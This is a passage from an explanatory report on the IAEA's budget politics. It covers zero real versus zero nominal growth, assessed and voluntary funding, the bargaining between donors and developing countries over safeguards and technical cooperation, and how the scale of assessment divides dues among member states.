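# The IAEA's budget politics: zero real growth, voluntary contributions and donor influence

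## What the IAEA does, how it sets a budget and where its money comes from

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It has a relationship agreement with the United Nations but its own members (180 states in mid-2025), governing bodies and budget. Members fund it through compulsory dues and voluntary contributions, many of which donors earmark for particular uses. Since the 1980s, governments have pressed to keep total dues from growing faster than prices. Over the same period they have given the Agency more to do, and much of its planned work now has to wait for voluntary contributions.

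### Duties and services

Most of the IAEA's work falls into four areas. Under safeguards, it uses inspections, measurements and analysis to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In safety, it writes standards to protect people and the environment from radiation, and helps states apply them. In nuclear security, it publishes guidance on protecting nuclear and other radioactive material from theft and sabotage and, when a state asks, helps build the means to prevent, detect and respond to an attack. Its development aid, called technical cooperation, consists of projects planned with the receiving government that introduce nuclear techniques, for example for treating cancer or managing water supplies, and train people to use them.

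Safeguards have a legal standing that most of the IAEA's other work lacks. Once the IAEA concludes a safeguards agreement with a state, it has the "legal obligation and authority" to apply safeguards there, according to *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), its current spending plan. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, requires every party without nuclear weapons to conclude such an agreement. The Congressional Research Service, in *IAEA Budget and U.S. Contributions* (2021), counted more than 180 countries where the Agency implements one. Writing safety standards is also a function of the IAEA under its founding treaty, the Statute, but states receive most safety, security and development help because they ask for it. The IAEA can therefore delay a training course until it has the money, but it has a legal duty to carry out inspections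 due under an agreement.

Governments disagree about how the budget should balance safeguards against the Agency's other work. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026), the European Union argued that the Agency has legal obligations under its safeguards agreements, "must be resourced to meet them", and will probably need more money as the quantity of nuclear material under inspection rises. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries that negotiates together, holds that promoting peaceful uses, ensuring safety and applying safeguards are equally important under the Statute and that the budget should reflect this. The legal obligation to apply safeguards only partly supports the EU's case, because it does not determine how much to spend on them. Members decide that amount in the budget. *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*, by Mayhew and Kirsten, describes the balance between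 "promotional" work (technical cooperation, nuclear applications, nuclear energy) and "non-promotional" work (safeguards, safety and security) as the usual sticking point in the negotiations.

### From the first draft to the September vote

Three bodies take part in setting the IAEA's budget. The Director General, who heads the Secretariat (the IAEA's staff), prepares it. The Board of Governors is the executive body and has 35 member states. The General Conference brings together all the members once a year, and each has one vote.

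The Board's make-up matters for money because every budget passes through the Board before reaching the General Conference. Under the IAEA Statute, the General Conference elects 22 of the 35 members by region, for two years. The outgoing Board designates the other 13, which are the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology and the most advanced state in each region that has none of those ten. The Statute allows the Board to designate the same states every year, whereas nearly all the elected members have to give up their seats after one term.

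The IAEA plans its work for two years at a time but budgets for one. Under *The Financial Regulations of the Agency* (2016), the programme of work covers two calendar years starting in an even-numbered year, currently 2026–2027, while the financial year is a single calendar year. So in 2025 the members negotiated a full programme, a budget for 2026 and preliminary estimates for 2027. In 2026 they considered a shorter document, the budget update for 2027.

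The budget process starts in the Secretariat, where departments work out their requests with informal guidance from governments. The Director General sends the draft to member states in the first quarter of the year. The draft 2027 update went out early, and the Group of 77 (2026) was commenting on it by 6 February. A working group with one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country considers the draft, and the Board's Programme and Budget Committee meets in early May to reach agreement. The Board makes its recommendation in June. Every member state must receive the documents at least six weeks before the General Conference opens, and the Conference votes in September.

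The Conference can approve the budget that the Board recommends or return all or part of it with recommendations. If it returns any part, the Board has to submit new estimates, because the Conference cannot set a figure of its own. Any government that wants a different total therefore has to get it into the text by June, and most of the bargaining happens in the spring. For the current budget, for example, the Director General proposed a total that would rise with prices, the members agreed during the negotiations on one that would not rise at all, and the Board sent that version to the Conference.

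The Board must approve the amount of the budget by two thirds of the members present and voting, and the General Conference needs the same majority for financial questions generally. A simple majority is enough for most other business. If all 35 Board members vote, a budget needs 24 votes, so 12 states can block it. If all 180 members vote in the General Conference, blocking takes 61. Because so few states can block a budget in the Board, the large contributors and the developing countries cannot safely ignore each other, and they usually end up with a text that both dislike but neither blocks. In May 2026 the European Union told the committee that it was worried about budgets frozen in cash terms but would support the 2027 draft "in the spirit of consensus". The Group of 77 called the 2026–2027 budget a product of "significant compromise" that left both the dues-funded work and development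 aid with less than the group thought necessary.

The General Conference approves a sum for each programme, and the Director General may move money between programmes only with the Board's prior consent. Money the Secretariat has not committed by the end of the first year carries over into the second. If circumstances change, the Director General can ask for revised estimates outside the normal timetable. Members used this procedure when inflation made the budget they had approved for 2023 too small, and a special session of the General Conference passed a higher one.

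### Three channels of money

Income reaches the IAEA through three channels, and a different kind of decision governs each.

Members fund the regular budget through assessed contributions, which are compulsory yearly dues. The 2026 budget is €442.1 million, of which €439.0 million is dues. Almost all of the remaining €3.1 million is interest and investment income. The regular budget has an operational portion for running costs and a small capital portion for large purchases and building works, and the Secretariat may not use money from one for the other. Safeguards fall under the regular budget because the Statute classes the cost of applying them as an administrative expense, to be shared among all members. According to Mayhew and Kirsten, inspections must be paid for from the regular budget, but donors may support research on safeguards technology or training.

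The Technical Cooperation Fund is the main source of money for development projects. Payments into it are voluntary, but the General Conference sets a yearly target on the Board's recommendation, and each member has a suggested share based on its share of the regular budget. The resolution *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024) set the 2025 target at €98 million, as the Board had recommended in June 2023. The target for 2026 is the same.

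Extrabudgetary contributions are voluntary payments outside both the regular budget and the Technical Cooperation Fund. Donors usually earmark them for a particular purpose, project or region. Some go to development projects that the Technical Cooperation Fund cannot cover. Others support programmes in the regular budget, including contributions to the Nuclear Security Fund, which pays for most of the IAEA's work against theft and sabotage. The General Conference does not set a target for extrabudgetary contributions.

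The plan for 2026 brings the three together in five lines:

| Line in the 2026 plan | € million | Share of total | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular budget, operational | 436.1 | 57.5% | Dues and a little other income |
| Regular budget, capital | 6.0 | 0.8% | Dues |
| Unfunded activities, operational | 159.4 | 21.0% | Extrabudgetary contributions, still to be found |
| Unfunded activities, capital | 28.2 | 3.7% | Extrabudgetary contributions, still to be found |
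| Technical cooperation | 129.1 | 17.0% | Technical Cooperation Fund and extrabudgetary contributions |
| Total | 758.9 | 100% | |

(The lines add up to 758.8 because of rounding. The Secretariat also counts one US dollar as one euro throughout. Members owe part of their dues in dollars, so the true value in euros moves with the exchange rate.)

The technical cooperation line combines money from two channels, the Technical Cooperation Fund and extrabudgetary contributions. The Secretariat expects the Fund to receive €92.1 million in voluntary contributions, 94% of the €98 million target, because some members pay less than their share or nothing. Receiving countries add €2.0 million to the Fund towards their own projects, and extrabudgetary contributions provide €35.0 million. By channel, the whole plan consists of €442.1 million from the regular budget (58%), €94.1 million from the Technical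 Cooperation Fund (12%) and €222.6 million in extrabudgetary contributions (29%).

The 58% is a share of a total that includes money the IAEA does not have. The Secretariat uses "unfunded" for planned work that the regular budget does not cover and for which it will look for donors. The two unfunded lines come to €187.6 million, a quarter of the plan. The IAEA writes only that "it is hoped" that extrabudgetary contributions will cover the capital part. If all the planned money arrives, the regular budget pays for 58% of the work. If none of the unfunded money arrives, the plan shrinks to €571.2 million and the regular budget's share rises to 77%, with no change in dues. A rise in that share could therefore be a sign that donors gave less.

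Past income gives some idea of where in that range the true figure lies. Total revenue was €724.1 million in 2024, according to the IAEA's financial statements. It fell to €708.2 million in 2025, and the Group of 77 (2026), commenting on the accounts, put the voluntary share at 34.7%, or about €246 million. The voluntary share in the plan for 2026 is roughly 41%. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, since they cover different years and the accounts follow different rules from the budget, but one would expect the share in the accounts to be lower if some of the money sought never arrives.

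The Secretariat wants €8.4 million in 2026 to replace ageing safeguards equipment, but the regular budget for that year contains nothing for this. The most pressing needs include portable gamma spectrometers, which identify radioactive material by the radiation it gives off, and a mass spectrometer for the laboratory. The rule that dues must pay for inspections evidently does not guarantee that they also pay for new inspection equipment.

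### What the regular budget buys

The Secretariat divides the operational regular budget into six programmes. Nuclear verification, which covers safeguards and a few related tasks, has been by far the largest since the late 1970s, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty led to many new safeguards agreements.

| Programme | 2026, € million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear verification | 171.4 | 39% |
| Policy, management and administration | 94.6 | 22% |
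| Nuclear techniques for development and the environment | 48.5 | 11% |
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and nuclear science | 47.7 | 11% |
| Nuclear safety and security | 42.8 | 10% |
| Management of technical cooperation | 31.1 | 7% |
| Total | 436.1 | 100% |

The 7% in the second-to-last row pays for the people who plan and manage development aid projects. The Technical Cooperation Fund and donors pay for the projects themselves, so the 7% doesn't include all the money for development aid. Verification's share of the plan drops from 39% to 29% when all sources are counted, because more of the voluntary contributions go to other programmes.

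The verification budget includes €150.1 million for carrying out safeguards. Less than half of that, €68.6 million, pays for the three divisions that each handle safeguards for a group of states. Another €25.0 million pays for instruments, €18.2 million for information technology, €14.4 million for the analysis of information and €12.6 million for laboratory services. Inspectors' visits are one part of a process in which staff collect and evaluate information about a state, decide what to check and how, do the checks in the field and in Vienna, and draw a conclusion.

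Salaries and benefits are the largest expense across the six programmes, at €324.1 million, or 74% of the operational regular budget. This is just under the 75% ceiling that the Director General set in the 2022–2023 budget period. Another €36.1 million, or 8%, goes on common services at the Vienna International Centre, which the IAEA shares with other UN bodies. That leaves about €76 million, or 17%, for everything else, including equipment, contractors, travel, consultants and training. A Director General who has to save money mid-year without cutting posts has to find most of the savings there.

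## Setting the total under zero real growth

Nominal growth is the increase in a budget's total, and real growth is that increase adjusted for inflation. A budget that rises by 5% in a year when prices rise by 3% has nominal growth of 5% and real growth of about 2%. Under zero real growth, members let the total rise only as fast as prices, so the IAEA should be able to pay for the same amount of work as before. Under zero nominal growth, they hold the total constant, and inflation reduces what it buys. The IAEA's members have kept the regular budget to zero real growth in most years since 1985, but they chose zero nominal growth for 2026, and the draft budget for 2027 also has zero nominal growth.

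### Which prices?

The budget total under zero real growth depends on how price increases are measured, and the IAEA has changed its method. In the early 2010s, according to the nuclear governance scholar Trevor Findlay in *What Price Nuclear Governance?* (2016), the Secretariat based its salary estimate on forecasts by the International Civil Service Commission, a UN body that deals with staff pay, and used the latest recorded increases for everything else. Since the 2020–2021 budget, it has added a "correction factor" to a forecast of euro-area consumer prices from a European Central Bank survey of professional forecasters. The IAEA's *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025* (2024) put the forecast at 2.1% and the factor at 0.1%, for a price adjustment of 2.2%. The adjustment was 3.8% for both 2026 and 2027, with the correction factor accounting for 1.8 points and leaving 2.0 points for forecast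 inflation.

Neither budget explains how the Secretariat derives the correction factor (the method is in a document from 2018), but it probably makes up for earlier forecasts that underestimated inflation. The Secretariat relies on forecasts made more than a year before it spends the money, so if prices rise faster than expected, the budget stays too low until a later adjustment. That would explain why the factor jumped from 0.1% to 1.8% while the inflation forecast barely moved. If so, nearly half of the 3.8% compensated for price rises that had already happened.

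A consumer price index is an odd guide to the costs of an organisation that spends most of its regular budget on staff. It can also fail to reflect jumps in particular bills. In preparing the 2025 budget, the Secretariat expected exceptionally high energy prices at its laboratories and Vienna headquarters to cost about €4.8 million a year, or 1.1% of the regular budget. The Director General decided to absorb this within the 2.2%, so all the programmes had to find savings in a year of officially zero real growth.

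Governments have also disagreed about what counts as growth. Findlay writes that the United States has long suggested that real growth should mean spending beyond what the Agency needs for its statutory obligations, especially safeguards. Under that definition, members could add money for inspections every year and still call the result zero real growth. Canada and Japan, among others, have argued for a strict definition that allows increases only for inflation.

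### What the freeze costs

The Secretariat first proposed zero real growth for 2026–2027, which meant raising the 2025 budget of €442.1 million by 3.8% in 2026 and by another 3.8% in 2027. The table compares the frozen budget with two versions of zero real growth, one using the IAEA's full adjustment and one using the consumer price forecast alone.

| € million | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Lost over two years |
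|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen budget | 442.1 | 442.1 | 442.1 | |
| Rising by 3.8% a year | 442.1 | 458.9 | 476.3 | |
| Shortfall against 3.8% | 0 | 16.8 | 34.2 | 51.0 |
| Rising by 2.0% a year | 442.1 | 450.9 | 460.0 | |
| Shortfall against 2.0% | 0 | 8.8 | 17.9 | 26.7 |

The IAEA also puts the reduction at €51.0 million. Two thirds of it falls in the second year, because by then the Agency has missed two adjustments, and the second would have applied to a larger sum.

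In 2027, €442.1 million would buy about 7% less than it did in 2025 by the IAEA's measure of prices, and about 4% less by forecast consumer prices. If the correction factor compensates for earlier losses, the 4% is roughly what the Agency loses to inflation during 2026 and 2027, while the 7% also includes purchasing power it had already lost, which the price formula would have restored. Both percentages are based on forecasts from October 2024, and the loss would be larger if inflation is higher than forecast.

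The Secretariat has identified savings of €4.4 million for the two years, less than a tenth of €51.0 million. Most of its costs are hard to freeze. A 2% pay rise would take €6.5 million a year out of other spending unless the Agency employed fewer people or cut benefits. It has begun cutting benefits. In *Financial situation of the IAEA* (June 2026), the EU welcomed savings "with regard to staff benefits" among the Secretariat's responses to the frozen budget.

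Members deliberately kept the price formula. The Board recommended omitting the adjustment "without prejudice" to the method, and in May 2026 the Group of 77 repeated that the two frozen years set no precedent against it. But if members return to zero real growth in 2028 and add only that year's inflation, they will start from €442.1 million, and the Agency will stay at least €34 million a year below the path the Secretariat first proposed. To recover the difference, members would have to approve an increase well above inflation, which they have rarely done.

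### The Geneva Group and the budget rounds

When the IAEA was young, it relied heavily on gifts in kind, such as experts provided free of charge. These gifts mattered less once the regular budget had expanded, according to David Fischer's 1997 history of the IAEA, which Findlay cites. As budgets grew across the UN system, the governments that paid most of the dues looked for ways to contain them.

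They have worked mainly through the Geneva Group, an informal club, founded in 1964, of large contributors to UN organisations. Findlay counted 17 members in 2016, each paying more than 1%, with the United Kingdom and the United States as permanent chairs. Most are Western or close allies of the West, but Russia and Mexico belong too. China was not on Findlay's list, although it is now one of the two largest payers. At the IAEA the members speak separately, but they coordinate their statements beforehand and sometimes lobby the Secretariat or other governments together. Because 12 votes can block a budget in the Board, the group can block one without all its members being on the Board.

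In the 1980s Western governments began pressing for zero real growth throughout the UN system, to stop budgets climbing and to force organisations to become more efficient. According to Findlay, the IAEA came under the policy in 1985. The first large exception he describes came in 2003, when members agreed on a one-off increase of 10% spread over 2004–2007, or about 2.4% a year. The George W. Bush administration supported the increase.

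Mohamed ElBaradei, Director General until late 2009, then sought much more. A commission of eminent persons backed him in 2008 and called for increases of about €50 million a year in real terms over several years. But as Findlay points out, the commission did not itself check the Agency's estimate of its needs. The table shows what Directors General requested and received in successive rounds.

| Budget | Request | Outcome |
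|---|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | 22% | 2.8% for 2008, all for prices |
| 2010 | 11% | 2.7% real growth and 2.7% for prices |
| 2011 | 11% | 3%, including 1% for prices |
| 2012 | Just over 5% | 2.1%, including 1.1% for prices |
| 2014 | 2.1% real growth | 0.3% real growth and 1.4% for prices |
| 2016 | 1.7% | 1.5%, including 0.1% for prices |
| 2025 | 2.2%, all for prices | 2.2% |
| 2026 | 3.8%, all for prices | Nothing |

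Large requests did not win large increases, and they annoyed the people who had to approve them. Ten governments signed a letter protesting the proposed budget for 2010. But the new Obama administration was willing to go above 5%, and after long negotiations the Board approved a total increase of about 5%. Yukiya Amano, who succeeded ElBaradei, inherited the request for 2011 and lobbied for it during a financial crisis. After that he asked for less. American support seems to have mattered a good deal, since both the 2003 increase and the one for 2010 had it.

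In 2013, after Congress had imposed automatic spending cuts, the United States refused to accept even an inflation adjustment to the IAEA's budget. By Findlay's account, this was the only time it had taken a harder line than its Geneva Group partners. Amano had asked for 2.1% real growth in 2014. The Board failed to agree in June, partly because several governments wanted no increase at all and partly because of a dispute over money for technical cooperation. The United States gave way on inflation in July. On 31 July, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA Budget* (2013), a special session of the Board settled on 0.3% real growth for 2014, plus 1.4% for prices, and zero real growth for 2015. The total for 2014 was €349.8 million.

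When inflation surged a decade later, the revised budget for 2023 included a further price adjustment of 4.9%. Nuclear Engineering International reported that this added €19.4 million and brought the total to €422.5 million. The IAEA later wrote that the adjustment had only "partially" eased the effect of inflation. Still, the increase shows that governments under budget pressure can agree to pay more when the reason is clear and the sum is limited. Zero real growth returned for 2025, when the 2.2% adjustment added €9.5 million.

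The IAEA's budget freeze for 2026 was part of a wider tightening of UN budgets. In 2016, Findlay observed that the IAEA was doing better than some other UN bodies, which already had zero nominal growth. In September 2025, the IAEA's members passed a General Conference resolution keeping its 2026 budget at the 2025 level (IAEA, 2025). In December, the UN General Assembly approved a 2026 regular budget of $3.45 billion for the United Nations itself, about 7% less than the year before (Global Issues, *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026*, 2025).

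For 2027 the Secretariat did not seek the price adjustment again and proposed zero nominal growth from the start, as the Group of 77 noted in the *G-77 and China statement during the Informal Meeting* (2026). Neither the group nor the European Union tried to reopen the total, but both objected to the freeze. In May the group described the missing adjustment as another reduction of 3.8%, and the European Union called the successive freezes real cuts that "will not be sustainable over time without affecting programmatic work".

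The General Conference then met from 14 to 18 September 2026 and failed to agree on any of its five traditional policy resolutions, according to Russia's mission in Vienna, quoted in RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026). Those resolutions set priorities for the Secretariat in areas such as safeguards, safety and technical cooperation. The Conference votes on the budget in a separate resolution, which the mission's statement did not mention, so the failure of the five does not show whether the 2027 budget passed. It does suggest that members could agree on little that autumn, and a repeat of the previous year's figure is about the least demanding budget they could be asked to accept.

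### Money for safeguards, money for development

The total also depends on a long-running bargain between two groups of states. The large Western contributors care most about safeguards, while developing countries, which hold a majority in the General Conference, care more about technical cooperation. Neither group can pass a budget alone, so an increase for one group's priority usually comes with a demand from the other.

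The trade goes back to the 1970s. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, safeguards grew to almost half of the Agency's budget by the early 1980s, while technical cooperation, the Agency's development aid, depended on voluntary payments. Developing countries argued that the Statute gives the Agency a duty to spread the benefits of nuclear technology, and that the treaty commits states that can help to do so. They wanted technical cooperation moved into the regular budget or, failing that, increased to match the growth in safeguards. In 1981 the General Conference called for technical cooperation to be funded from the regular budget or from a comparably predictable and assured source.

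The donors refused to put development aid in the regular budget. They said that such aid is voluntary by international custom and that they did not want to set a precedent for the UN's development agencies. They also worried that if one budget covered both aid and safeguards, developing countries could hold up money for safeguards until they got as much or more for aid, and might eventually insist on equal sums. The 1981 compromise was the system of targets and suggested shares for the Technical Cooperation Fund, planned three years at a time. Findlay calls the results "assessed voluntary contributions", a paradoxical arrangement that has lasted more than forty years.

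In an American diplomatic cable released by WikiLeaks, the French chargé d'affaires in Vienna called technical cooperation "the price we pay for developing countries' acquiescence" in safeguards, and the British ambassador said much the same. The United Kingdom paid about £2.7 million into the Fund in 2014, or about 0.02% of its £11.8 billion in total development aid. Findlay finds it hard to understand why donors resist including such small sums in the regular budget. Their fear of losing bargaining power is a reasonable explanation, since a government can be willing to pay £2.7 million and still object to having the amount decided by a vote it might lose.

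No fixed formula links spending on technical cooperation to spending on safeguards. Over the decade to 2014, technical cooperation spending varied between 50% and 69.5% of the regular budget's allocation for safeguards. In May 2026 the Group of 77 asked for the Technical Cooperation Fund's target to move "in tandem" with the operational regular budget, including price adjustments, and to reflect the growing number of states that draw on the Fund. It also wants the money saved by holding down staff costs to go to technical cooperation.

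If members added €10 million for safeguards, the operational regular budget would grow by 2.3%, and raising the Fund's €98 million target by the same percentage would add €2.2 million. The link therefore raises the cost of an increase by about a fifth, which is irritating for the payers but hardly prohibitive. The link also holds the target down when members hold down the regular budget, and the draft for 2027 freezes the target for another year. Had members applied the 3.8% adjustment to both the regular budget and the Fund, the target would have risen to €101.7 million and then €105.6 million. Developing countries have therefore forgone €11.3 million in target funding over the two years, on top of their share of the cuts in the regular budget.

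The aid dispute that held up the 2013 round led the Board to set up a working group on financing, which held 15 plenary meetings over nine months. Its September 2014 report mostly invited members to pay more into the Fund, and sooner. Findlay concluded that the old divisions remained, and twelve years later the Group of 77 was still asking for action on the report. Donors doubt the need for some projects and say they get too little time to examine the proposals. Findlay reports that they would apparently pay more if the programme were better run. Developing countries have been reluctant to accept major reform.

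Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) expressed the developing countries' grievance most sharply in July 2026, when it complained that the Agency spends most of its regular budget on safeguards and leaves technical cooperation to depend on voluntary money. The complaint is largely right about technical cooperation, but verification's 39% share of the regular budget is the largest, not a majority. Iran is also under unusually heavy inspection and has its own reasons for wanting less emphasis on safeguards.

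### Whether to have a ceiling at all

Supporters of zero real growth credit it with making the IAEA more efficient. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews the management of UN organisations, found in 2012 that the policy had been a "stimulus towards striving for efficiency gains and continuous reform". Under Amano, for example, each department had to cut its budget by 5% and then compete for the money released, a method borrowed from Japanese government budgeting. Department heads would probably not have volunteered for this without some limit on the budget.

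But the same inspectors found that zero real growth had to some extent kept the Agency from investing properly in infrastructure and technology. They noted that it spent about 0.6% of its budget on training staff, while many other UN organisations spent around 1%. Findlay thinks a ceiling is a crude way to control spending, because managers can meet it by trimming everything a little without deciding what matters least, and he thinks this happened at the IAEA. The damage is hard to see from one year to the next and shows up later in worn-out laboratories, old computer systems and reduced capacity for inspections.

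The scope for easy savings may also be shrinking. The Secretariat reported efficiencies of €10.7 million a year for 2022–2023, about €6.8 million for 2024–2025 and €4.4 million for 2026–2027. These sums are at different prices and may not cover identical periods, so they don't give a reliable rate of decline. Still, one would expect such a fall after an organisation has made the easier cuts. The Agency abolished a net total of about 47 full-time posts over the two earlier periods.

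For the governments that pay, the case for a ceiling is partly that they have other uses for the money, which in many capitals has to come from several ministries, and partly that they cannot easily tell which requests are necessary. For years they complained that the Secretariat did not explain how it had arrived at its figures, and Findlay agrees that the supporting evidence was often thin. A ceiling spares them from judging every claim, which is understandably attractive after a request for a 22% increase.

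The saving to each taxpayer is small, however. Even a state paying a quarter of the dues saves only about €8.6 million in 2027 by skipping both price adjustments. Voluntary contributions may also offset some of the saving. Carlson and Tilemann (2026), in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, point out that governments which insisted on low budgets paid voluntarily for the programmes they thought vital. In those cases the ceiling changed who decides how to spend the money at least as much as it reduced the amount. Requiring better evidence is also a more direct remedy for weak evidence than capping the budget. The Secretariat now briefs governments earlier and in more detail than it did under ElBaradei.

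Equal treatment is another argument for zero real growth. The same governments finance dozens of international organisations, and an exception for one invites requests from all the others. When the United Nations has had to cut its budget by 7%, it is reasonable to tell diplomats in Vienna that a freeze is generous. The IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* reports that governments weighed fiscal discipline against operational needs in much the same way when they negotiated the UN budget.

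A uniform percentage is not obviously equal treatment, though, because it ignores the IAEA's legal duty to inspect and the demand for its work. The IAEA has gained 20 members in ten years, and governments sometimes give it large new tasks between budgets. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran gave it verification work that it expected to cost €9.2 million a year, equal to 2.6% of the 2016 regular budget. Amano did not ask for higher dues that year and had to rely on voluntary contributions. After the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear power plant, about 200 staff left their normal duties to help with the response. *Sustaining the Nuclear Watchdog with a Grand Budgetary Bargain* (Findlay, 2016) reports that this work used up all the uncommitted money in the 2012 safety and security budget, and that other programmes also had to contribute.

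The United States helped found the equal-treatment policy but has made an exception for the IAEA. In 1999 a deal in Congress demanded zero nominal growth from the UN as a whole but exempted the IAEA. Carlson and Tilemann now want governments to go further, reconsider the role of the Geneva Group and judge each agency on its own needs. This seems the better principle, provided that someone outside the Secretariat checks the estimates. It would not settle the dispute over aid, because relaxing the ceiling only for legal duties would favour safeguards, and the developing countries could refuse to vote for it.

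Findlay proposes a "grand budgetary bargain" that would move technical cooperation, nuclear security and other core work into the regular budget. In return, all but the poorest countries would pay fees for the aid they receive. Both sides would have to give up something they have defended for decades. Moving the Fund's €98 million target into the regular budget would also raise dues by 22% without adding any money for inspections. Most of that money already reaches the Agency as voluntary payments, but under a ceiling on dues it would all count as growth.

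## Dividing the bill among member states

Once the members have agreed on a total, they divide it according to the scale of assessment, a table that gives each state's percentage. The scale the Director General submitted for 2026 covers 180 states and €439.0 million in dues. The smallest bill is about €4,200 and the largest is €109.8 million. The United States, China and Japan together owe 51% of the total.

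### From the United Nations scale to a bill

The IAEA takes most of its scale from the United Nations, whose members negotiate one every three years for their own regular budget. The UN scale follows national income, with reductions for poor and heavily indebted countries. Under it, no state pays less than 0.001% or more than 22% of the budget, and no least developed country pays more than 0.01%. The IAEA Statute requires the General Conference to be guided by the UN's principles. The Conference uses the previous year's UN scale, so the IAEA's rates for 2026 are based on the UN scale for 2025.

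The Secretariat then adjusts the UN rates so that they add up to 100%, a calculation explained in the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025). It sets the United States at 25% and leaves 21 states at the UN minimum of 0.001%. The other 158 members have to cover the remaining 74.979%, but their UN rates add up to 77.944%. The Secretariat therefore multiplies each of their rates by a coefficient:

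(100 − 25 − 0.021) ÷ (99.965 − 22 − 0.021) = 74.979 ÷ 77.944 = 0.96196

The result is the state's base rate. Nearly all of the coefficient's 3.8% reduction comes from the IAEA charging the United States 25% when the UN charges it 22%. The Secretariat describes the coefficient as compensation for the difference in membership between the two organisations, but IAEA members account for 99.965% of the UN scale.

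Next, the Secretariat splits the dues into €172.4 million for safeguards and €266.6 million for everything else. Each member pays its base rate on the second amount. Most also pay their base rate on the safeguards amount, but some of the poorest pay a little less, and 32 richer states make up the difference.

Canada, a mid-sized payer, is a useful example. Its UN rate of 2.543%, multiplied by 0.96196, gives a base rate of 2.446%. It owes that percentage of the €266.6 million for work other than safeguards, or €6.52 million. Canada is also one of the 32 richer states that together owe €111.4 million for safeguards. Their base rates add up to 64.552%, so Canada's share is 2.446 ÷ 64.552, or 3.789%, which comes to €4.22 million. Its total bill is €10.74 million.

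| | UN rate, 2025 | IAEA base rate, 2026 | Safeguards | Other work | Total | Payable as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000% | 25.000% | €43.13m | €66.64m | €109.77m | €94.50m + $15.27m |
| China | 20.004% | 19.243% | €33.18m | €51.29m | €84.47m | €72.72m + $11.75m |
| Canada | 2.543% | 2.446% | €4.22m | €6.52m | €10.74m | €9.25m + $1.49m |
| Burundi | 0.001% | 0.001% | €1,517 | €2,666 | €4,183 | €3,604 + $579 |

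The amounts are from the IAEA's *Barème des quotes-parts pour les contributions des États Membres au budget ordinaire* (2025), the French edition of the same document. The totals treat one dollar as equal to one euro. The safeguards money and the rest of the budget each have a euro part and a dollar part, and the Secretariat applies the same percentages to both parts. Across all members, the dollar part is $61.1 million, which presumably matches spending in dollars. If a euro cost $1.16, those dollars would be worth €52.6 million. A member that budgets in euros would then pay less than its official total, while the Agency would lose nothing on bills it pays in dollars.

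The IAEA's 2027 scale should be much the same, because the United Nations has set the same rates for 2025, 2026 and 2027. The next UN scale will start in 2028 and first affect IAEA bills in 2029.

### Shielding

The General Conference introduced the reduced rate for safeguards, called shielding, in 1971. Mayhew and Kirsten explain that most of the states that had to accept inspections under the new Non-Proliferation Treaty were developing countries, so the members gave them partial relief from the rising cost. A state qualified if its income per head was less than a third of the average of the ten richest members. The other members covered the shortfall in proportion to their base rates. In the committee that considered the plan, France recorded its disapproval, and Italy and South Africa recorded reservations (IAEA, 1971).

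In a Board debate recorded in the IAEA's *The Financing of Technical Assistance and the Financing of Safeguards* (1995), Russia's governor said that shielded states' share of the Agency's safeguards activity had risen from 19.5% in 1971 to 35.8% in 1994, while their share of the cost had fallen from 12.89% to 1.3%. The American governor wanted to abolish shielding. He said its founders had wrongly expected nuclear power to expand explosively and inspections to take place mainly in developed countries.

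Under the IAEA's *Revised Arrangements for the Assessment of Members' Contributions towards the Agency's Regular Budget* (1995), members agreed that shielded states would move to paying half their base rate for safeguards by 2000. The income test now used the average of the fifteen richest members, and the ten largest payers could not qualify for shielding, whatever their income per head. Algeria's governor said that the safeguards dues of many developing countries would rise more than tenfold. In return, developing countries wanted more money for technical cooperation. The United States said it would accept yearly increases of $3 million in the Technical Cooperation Fund's target only if the safeguards formula passed. The IAEA reported to the General Conference that the Board had recommended increases of at least $3.5 million for each of 1997 and 1998.

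Shielded states also won a promise that they would not have to pay for real growth in the safeguards budget. Richer states would have had to pay the full cost of any real increase. These included most of the governments pressing for a budget ceiling, so the promise gave them another reason to keep the ceiling.

In 2000 the General Conference decided to end shielding. *The Financing of Safeguards* (IAEA, 2000) froze the list of shielded states and sorted them by income into four categories, which would move to the full rate over 7, 12, 17 and 25 years. The change was due to start in 2004 but began in 2006, and for some states in 2008. Only the states in the 25-year category, mostly least developed countries, still pay less than the full rate. These 41 states paid 86% of it in 2025 and owe 88% in 2026. Their share of the full rate rises by two percentage points a year and will reach 100% in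 2032.

Viet Nam has the largest remaining discount. Its base rate of 0.153% would come to about €263,800 of the safeguards money, but it pays 88% of that, or €232,100, and saves €31,700. All 41 states together save about €71,000, of which the United States covers €27,600 and Canada €2,700, so shielding no longer matters much to anyone's budget.

If the members had kept the half rate and the frozen list, China, which was on that list, would be excused half its safeguards dues for 2026. That would be €16.6 million, about 60% of all the relief. The United States would pay €10.8 million more than its base rate, which would raise its share of the regular budget to 27.5%. The decision to end shielding saved the richer states this large and growing subsidy to China. But it put China in the 17-year category, which reached the full rate only in 2024, so China kept a shrinking discount for years after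 it had become one of the ten largest payers, a group the 1995 rules had excluded.

### A fixed American share and a rising Chinese one

The first IAEA scale, for 1958, set the largest payer's share at one third (IAEA, 1957). The United States accepted this but hoped that the 1959 scale would reflect any UN decision to lower the ceiling. The revised 1959 scale assigned 32.51% to the United States, 12.64% to the Soviet Union and 7.22% to the United Kingdom (IAEA, 1959). The American share later fell to about a quarter and stayed there.

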